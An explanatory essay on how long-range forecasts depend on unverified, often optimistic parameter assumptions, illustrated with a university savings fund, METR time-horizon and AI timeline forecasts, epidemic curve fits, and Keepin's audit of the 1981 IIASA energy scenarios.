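# How long-range forecasts depend on unverified assumptions that later prove optimistic

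## What makes a parameter key, and when is its assumed value optimistic?

A long-range forecast is an estimate of something years or decades from now, such as how much energy a country will use, what a railway will have cost by the time it opens, or when a machine will be able to do some kind of work. Governments, companies and households make these forecasts because they have to make decisions early. They usually work from a model, which can be as simple as a rough sum, and every model needs some numbers that its users cannot calculate and have to assume. For example, nobody can look up the next decade's growth rate, so someone picks a value that seems reasonable and bases the rest of the calculation on it. If that value was too favourable, the forecast may look sound for years before it fails.

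To judge whether a forecast failed, though, one has to know what its author was claiming, and people use the word loosely.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and worst cases

Suppose a couple want to have £60,000 to pay for their newborn daughter's university education when she turns eighteen. They plan to put £2,400 into a fund at the end of each year and assume the fund will grow by 5% a year. At that rate, it would hold about £67,500 after the eighteenth payment.

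Suppose the couple tell a grandparent that their daughter will have about £67,500. This is a forecast, a claim about what will actually happen, and it assumes that they will keep paying. If the daughter ends up with £50,000, the forecast was wrong, whatever the reason.

Suppose they say instead, "If we pay in £2,400 a year and the fund grows by 5%, she will have £67,500." This is a conditional projection, and only an arithmetic error could make it false. If they both lost their jobs and stopped paying, the projection would still be correct, because its condition was never met. But the grandparent learns nothing from it about how likely the condition is.

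A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. The couple might imagine a long spell of weak growth in which one of them loses a job in the sixth year, they stop their payments for two years, and the fund grows by only 2% a year throughout. The fund then reaches about £45,400. They don't need to give this scenario a probability, but its parts must fit together. Here they do, because the weak economy explains both the lost job and the poor returns.

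The worst case is the least favourable outcome that the couple agree to consider, say sixteen payments and no growth, which leaves £38,400. They decided to leave out worse outcomes, such as the fund losing money or its manager stealing it, and every worst case involves a decision of this kind.

The IPCC (2018), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, uses "forecast" only for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and "projection" for a result that depends on assumptions, for example about future technology, that may not come true. The IPCC (2007), repeating a definition from one of its earlier reports, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it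 "most likely". In practice, readers probably also treat a projection as a forecast when they forget that it depends on assumptions.

Forecasters can lose track of the conditions their own forecasts depend on. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dates for milestones in AI, had implied in its supporting documents that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that they had not thought much about this and that some of them were assuming the opposite. They now give dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a milestone missed because a government halted development would no longer count as a failed forecast.

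A worst case depends heavily on how extreme a value the appraiser considers reasonable. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, asks appraisers to give a range from the lowest to the highest value an impact "might reasonably take". For the worst case on a road, they might use the P90 cost, which only one in ten comparable roads exceeds. The Treasury adds that such figures often miss tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic.

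### Parameters, and the few that are key

A parameter is a number that a model takes as given. The couple's calculation has three. They control the payment, and their daughter's birthday fixes the number of years, but they had to assume the growth rate.

A parameter is key when its plausible range of values changes the forecast enough to change a decision. The couple's fund just reaches its £60,000 target if it grows by about 3.7% a year. If they think anything from 2% to 6% is plausible, the total could be anywhere from about £51,400 to £74,200. The growth rate is key because at the low end they ought to pay in more, starting now, and at the high end they can keep their contributions as they are. Whether the annual account charge is £5 or £20 changes the total by only about £400, which wouldn't affect their decision unless the fund was going to land almost exactly on the target.

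The Treasury calls the crossover point a switching value, meaning the value of a variable at which an option stops being worth the money. *The Green Book 2026* requires appraisers, at a minimum, to calculate switching values for their preferred option and to carry out a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and measuring how much the result changes.

Whether a parameter is key depends on the decision as well as the model. If the couple had wanted only £40,000, the growth rate would not be key, because eighteen payments with no growth come to £43,200. The total would still vary just as much with the growth rate, but that variation would not affect what they do.

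An assumed value is unverified if nobody has yet tested it against evidence that could show it to be wrong. A value can therefore have some evidence behind it and still be unverified. The couple may have taken their 5% from the fund's record over the past twenty years, which is a sensible place to look, but their assumption is about the next eighteen years, which have not happened yet. Some parameters can never be fully verified because they are partly value judgements. Treasury appraisers, for example, discount future benefits by 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, so £1,000 of benefit in year five counts as £842 today. No observation can settle how much a later benefit ought to count, though the discount rate may still be a key parameter.

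### Four terms from AI forecasting

Much of the vocabulary of AI forecasting comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It measures how hard the task is, not how long the system can run by itself, a misreading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects. METR (2026) puts the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the task was to operate a computer by sight.

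The 2025 paper put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon at about seven months since 2019, and possibly less since 2024. Growing from two hours to sixteen hours takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the seven-month pace but 12 months if each doubling takes four months.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so programmers with an uplift of 2 finish in half the time. An uplift estimate has to specify the work it applies to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also requires computing power for experiments, which faster staff do not increase.

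The AI Futures Project defined a milestone called the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says a company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company does not have to lay anybody off.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because one of its 33 parameters could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. An AI policy suited to one of these dates would probably be wrong for the other.

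### A wrong number or a wrong model

The couple's doubt about whether the fund will grow by 3% or 5% is parameter uncertainty, because they accept the form of the model but don't know the value of a number in it. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, including its equations, steps and omissions. The couple's model omits any rise in the price of a university education, which is a serious structural flaw. If that price rises by 3% a year, an education that costs £60,000 today will cost about £102,000 when their daughter is eighteen, and the fund will fall far short even with 6% growth. The couple could have tried every growth rate from 2% to 6% without discovering this, because the error was in the target.

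Improving a model can turn a doubt about its structure into a doubt about the value of a parameter. Once the couple add a term for rising prices, they have a new parameter and can see that they had been assuming it was zero. Similarly, in METR's example, the modellers turned the question of whether the time horizon grows exponentially or faster into a number they can vary. This is useful, but it doesn't tell them which value is right. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

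Changing a model's structure can shift a forecast more than new data does. When the group rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and it attributed more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new observations. About one year of the delay came from including the computing power that experiments use, which the older model had left out.

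### Why the check comes too late

The couple have to choose their payment now, but the evidence about their assumed 5% return will come in slowly over eighteen years. Suppose the fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. After three years the average return then has a standard error of nearly 9 points, which makes a true rate of 3% indistinguishable from one of 5%. Even on the daughter's eighteenth birthday the standard error is about 3.5 points, and by then it is too late to make larger payments from the start. Compound growth can also turn an error too small to notice early on into a large one by the end. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast AI progress accelerates can shift the dates dramatically.

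Some evidence is available before a project is built. The Treasury recommends pilot studies and evaluations of earlier programmes, and it has public bodies compare the values assumed in past appraisals with what actually happened. This evidence helps in choosing a better value for the next project, but that value remains unverified until the project is built.

In AI, the tests used to measure a parameter can also become unreliable. By May 2026, METR was marking time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks could no longer measure them properly. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

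Evidence may also exist but be unavailable to outsiders. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the pace of AI development there was, very roughly, twice that of previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers have tested that factor of two to some extent, but outsiders who use it in a forecast are taking it on trust.

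### Optimistic about what?

The Treasury defines optimism bias as a systematic tendency to be over-optimistic about key assumptions, with costs and timescales proving higher than appraisers expected and benefits proving lower. The favourable direction is clear for a road, because almost everyone involved wants it to be cheap, quick to build and useful. More generally, a value is optimistic if it makes an outcome look sooner, cheaper, larger or safer than it proves to be. Until the outcome is known, a critic can therefore say that a value is at the favourable end of its plausible range, but not that it was optimistic.

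"Optimistic" is ambiguous in AI forecasts. A short doubling time is good news to an investor and bad news to somebody who thinks safety research needs another ten years. An assumed value can make a capability look closer than it is, or it can make the capability look safer than it is. Finding one error does not establish the direction of the other. A forecaster might expect very capable systems to arrive in 2028 and be easy to control, and then see them arrive in 2040 and prove hard to control. Another might get the date right but badly misjudge the harm. The date and the harm may well be connected, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, but that further assumption needs its own evidence.

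The evidence about harm is also weaker. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) acknowledges that societal impacts are harder to evaluate than capabilities, which researchers can score on a test. Mother Jones notes that many premises of the argument from fast progress to catastrophe remain hotly contested. The METR study at Anthropic concerned pace, and a doubled pace does not settle those premises. From here on, we therefore specify whether an assumption is optimistic about cost, toward early arrival, or toward low harm.

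Forecasts of AI timing have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made many checkable numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress on those numbers was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario had therefore erred toward early arrival. Then in August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues read the METR study as implying a speedup of that size, which would mean the forecast had erred toward late arrival.

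The wording is conditional ("would be") because METR's estimate of the total speed-up is loose and not everyone accepts its direction. METR's researchers would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems handle far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks and forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Assumptions also prove too pessimistic, with a cost lower, a harm smaller or a date earlier than the forecaster assumed, often enough that these errors need counting. Counting only the optimistic errors would make forecasters look biased even if they missed equally often on either side, so what follows includes both.

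## How does a small error in one parameter become a large error in the forecast?

The effect of a wrong growth rate depends on what is being forecast. The same error in doubling time might shift the predicted date of a milestone by a couple of years but could put the predicted quantity off by a factor of 64.

### Steady growth

As an illustration, suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when one will reach 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon has to grow 128-fold, which takes seven doublings. If growth is steady,

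time to target = number of doublings × doubling time

Seven doublings take 28 months if the doubling time is four months, and 49 months if it is seven. The error is only proportional here, so a doubling time that is 10% too short makes the predicted wait 10% too short.

Now suppose the forecaster picks a date and asks how long the horizon will be by then. After 28 months, the four-month doubling time gives 2,048 hours and the seven-month one gives 256, a ratio of 8. After 56 months the figures are 262,144 and 4,096, a ratio of 64. Each time the wait doubles, the ratio is squared. (Errors also compound when someone multiplies several probabilities together, as estimates of AI risk often do.)

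A mistake about the starting level matters much less. If the horizon today is 8 hours but the forecaster thought it was 16, the forecast will be double the true value at every later date, and the target will be reached one doubling time later than forecast.

Real growth is also bumpy, and the bumps add an error of their own. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene, whose costs had tended to fall exponentially. They split the error of a forecast into two parts. One comes from estimating the trend wrongly, and it grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. The other comes from random shocks, which pile up more slowly because they partly cancel out. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error (measured on the logarithm of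 the cost) is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the wrong trend. With ten years of data, the terms are 5 and 2.5 for a forecast five years ahead, so the shocks contribute more to the error. The terms are equal at ten years ahead, and at forty they are 40 and 160. In general, the wrong trend contributes more once a forecast extends further ahead than its data go back, which is common with a new technology.

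To test this, Farmer and Lafond chose various past dates, fitted a trend to the five yearly changes before each one, and forecast up to twenty years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew much as the theory predicted, once it allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next. However, they had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because these showed no statistically significant improvement, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

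### When doublings speed up or slow down

Steady growth assumes that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose instead that the first takes D months and each later doubling takes q times as long as the last. Adding up n doublings gives

total time = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

With D = 4 and q = 0.9, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. These are the totals for three values of q:

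| q | 7 doublings | 14 doublings | Any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.9 months | 30.8 months | less than 40 months |
| 1 (steady) | 28 months | 56 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 37.9 months | 111.9 months | no limit |

In the last column, q is below 1, so qⁿ shrinks toward zero with each doubling and the total time can never exceed D/(1 − q), which is 40 months here, however large the target. Someone who chooses q = 0.9 has therefore nearly decided the answer before looking at the target. The starting point hardly matters either. Starting from one minute instead of the true 16 hours adds almost ten doublings. At a steady four months each, these would delay the 2,048-hour horizon by more than three years, but with q = 0.9 the delay is about one year.

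As alternatives to steady growth in the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, multiplied each successive doubling time by 0.9 or 1.1. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist recounts trying to calculate the 2030 time horizon from the faster curve and getting −2542 − 11372i. The formula has no sensible value for 2030 because the curve reaches infinity before then. The physicist accepted that such a curve might still be a fair approximation over a short period. This seems right, but the forecaster would have to know how short that period is.

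It would be hard to estimate q from a year of observations. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months, after twelve months it would be about 108 hours with q = 1.1, 128 hours with steady growth, and 167 hours with q = 0.9. All three fit easily within METR's factor-of-two error bars.

There is also no reason why q should stay constant. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a forecaster who counts doublings treats them as equal steps, and at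 least some of METR's doublings were not equally difficult.

### Why a wrong forecast looks right at first

The logistic curve is the standard model for quantities that grow exponentially for a while and then level off at a ceiling. If C is the current level, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − C/K). Far below the ceiling this is almost exactly r, and growth is approximately exponential, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* notes.

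For example, we can compare an exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every four months with a logistic curve that has the same starting value and initial growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000.

| Months | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall of the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 27 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 53 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

Suppose growth follows the logistic curve but a forecaster assumed the exponential one. The forecast stays within 10% of the actual value for more than two years, which most people would call a good record, but about two years later it is eleven times too high.

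Early data can't settle where the ceiling is because the ceiling affects growth only through C/K, the current level divided by the ceiling. When the level is 10, a ceiling of 1,000 slows growth by 1% and a ceiling of 10,000 slows it by 0.1%. To tell these apart, the forecaster would have to measure growth to better than one part in a hundred, and even then a slightly different estimate of r, the growth rate without a ceiling, would hide the difference. The forecaster can locate the ceiling only after growth has visibly slowed, when the forecast is already failing.

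*Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* had this problem in 2020. The paper fitted a Richards curve, a more flexible relative of the logistic, to reported cases in two Brazilian states. The curve followed the data closely and implied that São Paulo would have 2,276,152 cases by the end of the epidemic. The paper called its own estimates "highly unrealistic", since nothing guaranteed that the epidemic would keep following the curve.

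Forecasters can just as easily see a ceiling too early. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had passed its inflection point, where it stops accelerating, on 6 June 2025. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so on this fit horizons could at most double from their level on that date. They cautioned that data alone could not rule out either an exponential or a plateau, and that a more elaborate version of their model would stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

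The wait turned out to be shorter. The next AI system overshot the S-shaped curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). The fitting method may have been part of the problem. It minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the influence to the few newest systems, because their horizons are by far the longest. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for an old system as for a new one.

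Astral Codex Ten lists other ceilings that forecasters announced too soon. Year after year, energy forecasters expected additions of solar power to level off, but the additions kept growing. The airspeed record, however, did stall, at about 3,500 km/h. Knowing that growth must end eventually doesn't tell forecasters when it will. For a process that nobody understands, the essay suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this gives AI progress another seven years or so and a 22% chance of a change of trend within two. The 22% is a starting guess at best, because it depends on an assumed probability distribution and the author admits to not knowing what that distribution means for AI.

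Besides a steady exponential and a plateau, an accelerating curve can also fit the data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's more recent results, and all four fitted about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a 125-year time horizon was July 2032 with steady exponential growth and December 2029 with an accelerating curve, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. A METR researcher objected that the alternatives to a steady exponential would probably fit worse on the older data, which go back to 2019, but the fits remained close when the reanalysis added those data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up, but several accelerating curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

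### Thresholds

In the examples so far, a small error had to build up over time. Near a threshold it can change the forecast at once.

Suppose a household is choosing between a new boiler and a heat pump that costs £6,000 more, and both would last fifteen years. The heat pump works out £150 cheaper overall if it saves £410 a year, but £150 more expensive if it saves £390. An error of 5% in the saving is enough to change which option is cheaper, though the household loses little by choosing wrongly because the two cost almost the same overall.

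A forecast of what people will buy can be even more sensitive to a small error. Imagine an energy model that gives the cheaper option to each of ten million identical households. At £410 it predicts ten million heat pumps, and at £390 it predicts none. Everything that depends on this number, such as the demand for electricity, jumps with it. An energy forecast by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) had a similar threshold for breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn. Real households differ, so the switch would be gradual, and the sudden jump comes partly from the modeller's decision to treat them all alike.

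Other thresholds are real, such as the one between an infection that spreads and one that dies out. If each infected person infects 1.05 others on average, 1,000 new cases in one round of infection grow to about 11,500 fifty rounds later (ignoring immunity). At 0.95, they fall to 77. A forecaster who measures this average to within 10% may still not know whether there will be an epidemic.

Deadlines also create thresholds. Assuming steady growth, the reanalysis of METR's data estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. At those rates, the seven doublings needed to reach a 2,048-hour horizon would take 26 to 36 months. A government that needs 30 months to prepare for that horizon might be anywhere from four months late to six months early.

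### Putting averages into a curved function

Suppose a forecaster thinks that doubling times of four months and seven months are equally likely, and runs the model once with their average, 5.5 months. Starting from 16 hours, the model gives a time horizon of about 545 hours after 28 months. Running it separately with each doubling time gives 2,048 hours for four months and 256 hours for seven. The average of those two results is 1,152 hours, more than twice the forecast from the single run.

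This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. If a function f curves upward, the average of its outputs is at least as large as its output for the average input:

average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x)

For a function that curves downward, the inequality is reversed. For a straight line the two sides are equal, so averaging the doubling time doesn't bias the date of reaching 2,048 hours. That date is either 28 or 49 months away, an average of 38.5 months, and seven doublings at the average doubling time of 5.5 months also take 38.5 months. But a forecaster with the same uncertainty who averages doublings per year, taking 3 and 1.71 to get 2.36, will arrive at 35.6 months, which is biased early by about three months.

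Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost, which the true cost is equally likely to be above or below, because the average in their model can grow without limit. When the trend is uncertain, there is always a small chance that costs are rising exponentially. Over a long enough period, this chance dominates the average and drives it toward infinity, even for a technology that is very likely getting cheaper.

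Estimates of success rates can be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. Half of the tasks of that length are harder, and it succeeds on 35% of those and 97% of the easier half. Its overall success rate is 66%, because the harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones can raise it.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims that this effect makes METR's 80% time horizons too long by roughly a factor of ten. METR researchers replied that their method already more or less averages over easy and hard tasks, and the author withdrew the statement that METR had considered only tasks of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that the results differed because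 the human times for many tasks are estimates that nobody has checked by timing a person, and the reanalysis had counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

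## What did the audit of the IIASA energy forecast find?

IIASA is a research institute near Vienna where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked together. In 1973 it began a study of the world's energy supply, which it published in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. The study involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) estimates that it took at least 225 person-years and had a research budget of at least $6.5 million. Bill Keepin had come to the institute in 1981 to work on the study's computer models, but what he found troubled him enough that he audited them instead.

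### The study and its conclusions

The study divided the world into seven regions and described two scenarios for the years 1980 to 2030. The High scenario assumed fast economic growth and the Low scenario assumed slower growth. Between 1975 and 2030, the energy delivered to the world's users roughly quadruples in the first and grows about two and a half times in the second, according to tables reprinted by Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*. (Wolf Häfele had led the study.)

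Three models produced the forecast's numbers. MEDEE-2 estimated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles. MESSAGE then calculated the cheapest way to meet that demand, within limits on how fast companies could extract each fuel and build each kind of plant. IMPACT estimated the capital, land and labour this would take. According to the documentation, the analysts passed results from model to model in a loop until everything was consistent.

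The team said the scenarios were not predictions, but Häfele drew what he called robust conclusions from them. Coal use would grow as much as fivefold, and nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 in both scenarios. Keepin calculated that that much nuclear power would require completing a 1,000-megawatt plant every four to six days for fifty years.

A conclusion is robust if it survives reasonable changes in its assumptions. Keepin gave two reasons to doubt that the IIASA forecast's conclusions were robust, first in a 1983 working paper and then in a 1984 journal article, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*.

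### Inputs that came out as outputs

Keepin first tried to reproduce the scenarios with a hand calculator instead of the models. He worked mainly on the region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. He took the cheapest source of energy, used as much of it as the assumed limits allowed, and then moved on to the next cheapest.

The auditor needed almost no calculation to check the coal forecast. The IIASA team had assumed a ceiling on the region's own coal production that rose from 550 gigawatt-years a year in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015 and then stayed level. The model's output followed this ceiling for the whole fifty years.

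Electricity took slightly more work, because each kind of power plant had a ceiling on how fast it could spread. In most cases the ceiling came from the formula

yₜ = γyₜ₋₁ + g

Here yₜ is the capacity that companies can add each year in period t, γ is a growth factor greater than 1, and g is the amount they can add at the start. Permitted additions therefore grow exponentially. Choosing γ, g and the starting date for the fast breeder reactor in effect set its growth curve before anyone ran the model. Keepin's electricity figures matched the model's up to 2010 in the High scenario and for 35 years in the Low one, then diverged slightly because MESSAGE added a penalty for leaving coal plants idle.

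Keepin also found that IMPACT's results were never fed back into the demand model, so a shortage of capital or labour could not have reduced the projected demand for energy. The study's own report said this link existed only "in theory". The report also gave little evidence for the inputs and called some of them "guesstimates".

Häfele and Rogner accepted that the coal output followed the ceiling but denied that this was a fault. "There is nothing easier than a solved problem," they wrote, arguing that someone first had to work out the ceilings. For example, coal experts had estimated how much Western Europe could mine, because its region also included Australia and South Africa, and a single regional figure would have treated their coal as Western Europe's own. Häfele and Rogner left the loop open because the energy sector is small compared with the rest of the economy and they could not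 confidently trace its effects on the whole.

Schrattenholzer (1984), who had helped write the scenarios, explained in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* why the model's results were so constrained. When the work began around 1977, there were serious doubts about whether the world could meet its energy demand at all. The team raised the supply limits and lowered demand until the two just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization".

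This is a reasonable defence of the work that went into the inputs, but making it means conceding Keepin's point that the results came from the inputs. Someone who doubted the ceiling on coal had no reason to doubt it less after seeing the model's output.

### An advantage of three dollars

Where the limits left a choice, cost determined the result. The study gave costs in 1975 dollars per kilowatt-year, which is the electricity supplied by one kilowatt of power over a year. Hydroelectric power cost $85, the ordinary light-water reactor $136, the fast breeder $143 and coal $152 to $154. The team assumed that most of these costs would stay constant for fifty years.

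Light-water reactors were $7 cheaper than breeders as long as they could use the cheaper of the team's two categories of uranium, which cost $66 per kilogram rather than $110. In the region Keepin studied most closely, the cheaper uranium ran out in 2005, and the cost of electricity from light-water reactors jumped from $136 to $146. Breeders, available since 2000, were now $3 cheaper, an advantage of about 2%. Because MESSAGE minimized total cost, from then on it added breeders as fast as the limits allowed and phased out light-water reactors. Assuming a breeder cost 2.5% higher would have eliminated the advantage.

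The date of the jump depended on the team's very uncertain estimate of how much uranium belonged in the cheap category. The team had put 1.6% of Latin America's uranium in that category. Keepin calculated that with 8.7%, the jump in the Low scenario would come after 2030 and the region would never build a breeder.

In the region covering South and Southeast Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, the Low scenario included breeder reactors even though cheap uranium remained in 2030. Keepin searched the input files and found an undocumented cut in the cost of coal power for the first 25 years. This cut held back light-water reactors early on and apparently left a gap that breeders filled.

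Häfele and Rogner replied that the two nuclear costs were close for a good reason. An earlier part of the study had concluded that uranium could support a system of light-water reactors alone until 2020 or 2030, but not much longer. They argued that the world would therefore need breeders, and they didn't want a model that stopped in 2030 to give results that would make no sense soon afterwards. This is a good argument for breeders if the uranium estimate was right, but it rests on that estimate, and the cost calculation adds almost nothing to it.

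### The test for the USA and Canada

Keepin then raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% in the Low scenario for the USA and Canada. To make the result feasible, he also raised the limit on coal extraction by what he reported as 7%. Coal's share of electricity in 2030 rose from 8% to 85%, and nuclear power's fell from 77% to zero.

In its own test, the IIASA team had doubled the cost of every way of generating electricity. Demand for electricity fell by only 8%, which made the scenarios look robust. The table shows how the two tests change the costs once the cheap uranium has run out.

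| Dollars per kilowatt-year | As assumed | All doubled | Nuclear raised 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 85 | 170 | 85 |
| Fast breeder | 143 | 286 | 166 |
| Light-water reactor | 146 | 292 | 169 |
| Coal | 152–154 | 304–308 | 152–154 |

Doubling every cost leaves the order unchanged, so breeders still rank ahead of coal in the model. The 16% increase puts coal ahead of both reactors. The study's test could show whether people would use less electricity if it cost more, but not whether it would come from a different source.

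IIASA's own researchers had already come across this problem in 1975, when they varied the costs in an early version of the supply model and found that one technology's share of total energy could go from nothing to over 70%. The final report did not cite that work.

Häfele and Rogner ran Keepin's test through the real model, which took about five minutes, and got a less dramatic result. With nuclear costs 16% higher and the coal limit 7% higher, the region still had 160 gigawatts of nuclear output in 2030. They also found that Keepin's 7% was misleading because it compared the coal he needed over the whole fifty years with the most that the original limits would have allowed. By 2030 his annual coal extraction was 2,788 gigawatt-years, almost 40% more than the original limit of 2,000. Even with that much coal, their model still had 17 gigawatts of nuclear output.

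They were right about the coal, and Keepin should not have called a 40% increase a minor change. But their own rerun also shows that the forecast was fragile. Nuclear output in 2030 fell from 491 gigawatts to 160, or from 77% of the region's electricity to about a quarter, while output from coal rose more than sevenfold. Only the extraction limit, another unverified assumption, kept coal from supplying the rest.

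### What were the scenarios for?

According to Häfele and Rogner, Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the exercise. They distinguished three uses of a mathematical model. A physicist who knows a law of nature can use one to predict, and an economist can use one to extend recent trends for a few years. The IIASA team used theirs to describe several conceivable futures and keep each one internally consistent, so that, for example, no region burned more coal than it could mine or import. They knew that this type of model switches to whichever option is slightly cheaper, which mostly doesn't happen in the real world.

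They thought the broad picture followed from a much simpler calculation. If eight billion people in 2030 each use energy at an average rate of 3 to 4 kilowatts, the world needs 24 to 32 terawatts. They considered this rate modest because North Americans then used about 10 kilowatts each and Europeans about 5. Schrattenholzer likewise said the scenarios were largely the product of expert judgement. He added that none of the critics had produced an alternative in comparable form.

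Much of this is persuasive if the scenarios were only scenarios, but their results were described as "robust". If a 16% change in one cost removes two thirds of a region's nuclear output, the model is no basis for telling governments that nuclear power will have a similar share whatever happens. Both scenarios produced a 23% share partly because they used the same costs for every technology.

In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, Brian Wynne (1983) set out to explain how such a large study could have got into such a muddle. He had at first thought Keepin's findings only mildly interesting, but changed his mind when he heard colleagues dismiss them as something everybody in the field already knew. He checked the study's publications and what other experts believed, and found that both contradicted this claim. The publications described an iterative set of models, in which a built-in rule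 corrects each result before the next round. According to Wynne, the analysts had instead rerun the models with altered inputs until they were satisfied with the output, and had not documented the process.

Wynne blamed the conditions the analysts worked in more than the analysts themselves. In an established science, specialists know one another's methods well enough to notice an exaggerated claim, even when the published paper leaves a lot out. A study that draws on physics, economics, geology and psychology has no such group of specialists to check it. Its breadth also forces the analysts to rely more on their own judgement, while governments want answers that look certain. The team had also promised to establish the facts of the energy problem and leave politics out. Wynne argued that such a promise guards against an individual's deliberate bias but does little about assumptions the whole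 team shares.

His account is an interpretation of documents and conversations, and it can't show that closer review would have caught the problem. But it fits what happened elsewhere. Wynne quotes a 1977 review of the US government's energy models, which found that their owners had neglected to document and validate them, so outsiders could hardly tell whether they worked.

### What happened to the costs

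Some of the study's cost assumptions proved optimistic almost immediately. Keepin cites figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency showing that by 1982 the real cost of electricity from both coal and nuclear plants had more than doubled from the values in the study. If both costs had risen at the same rate, the model's choice between them would have stayed the same, as it did in the study's own test. But the agency also found that the cost of building nuclear plants was rising faster than the cost of building coal plants, except possibly in Canada and France. The study had assumed that nuclear electricity would be cheaper than electricity from coal for fifty years, but within about a year of publication it already cost more in parts of the USA.

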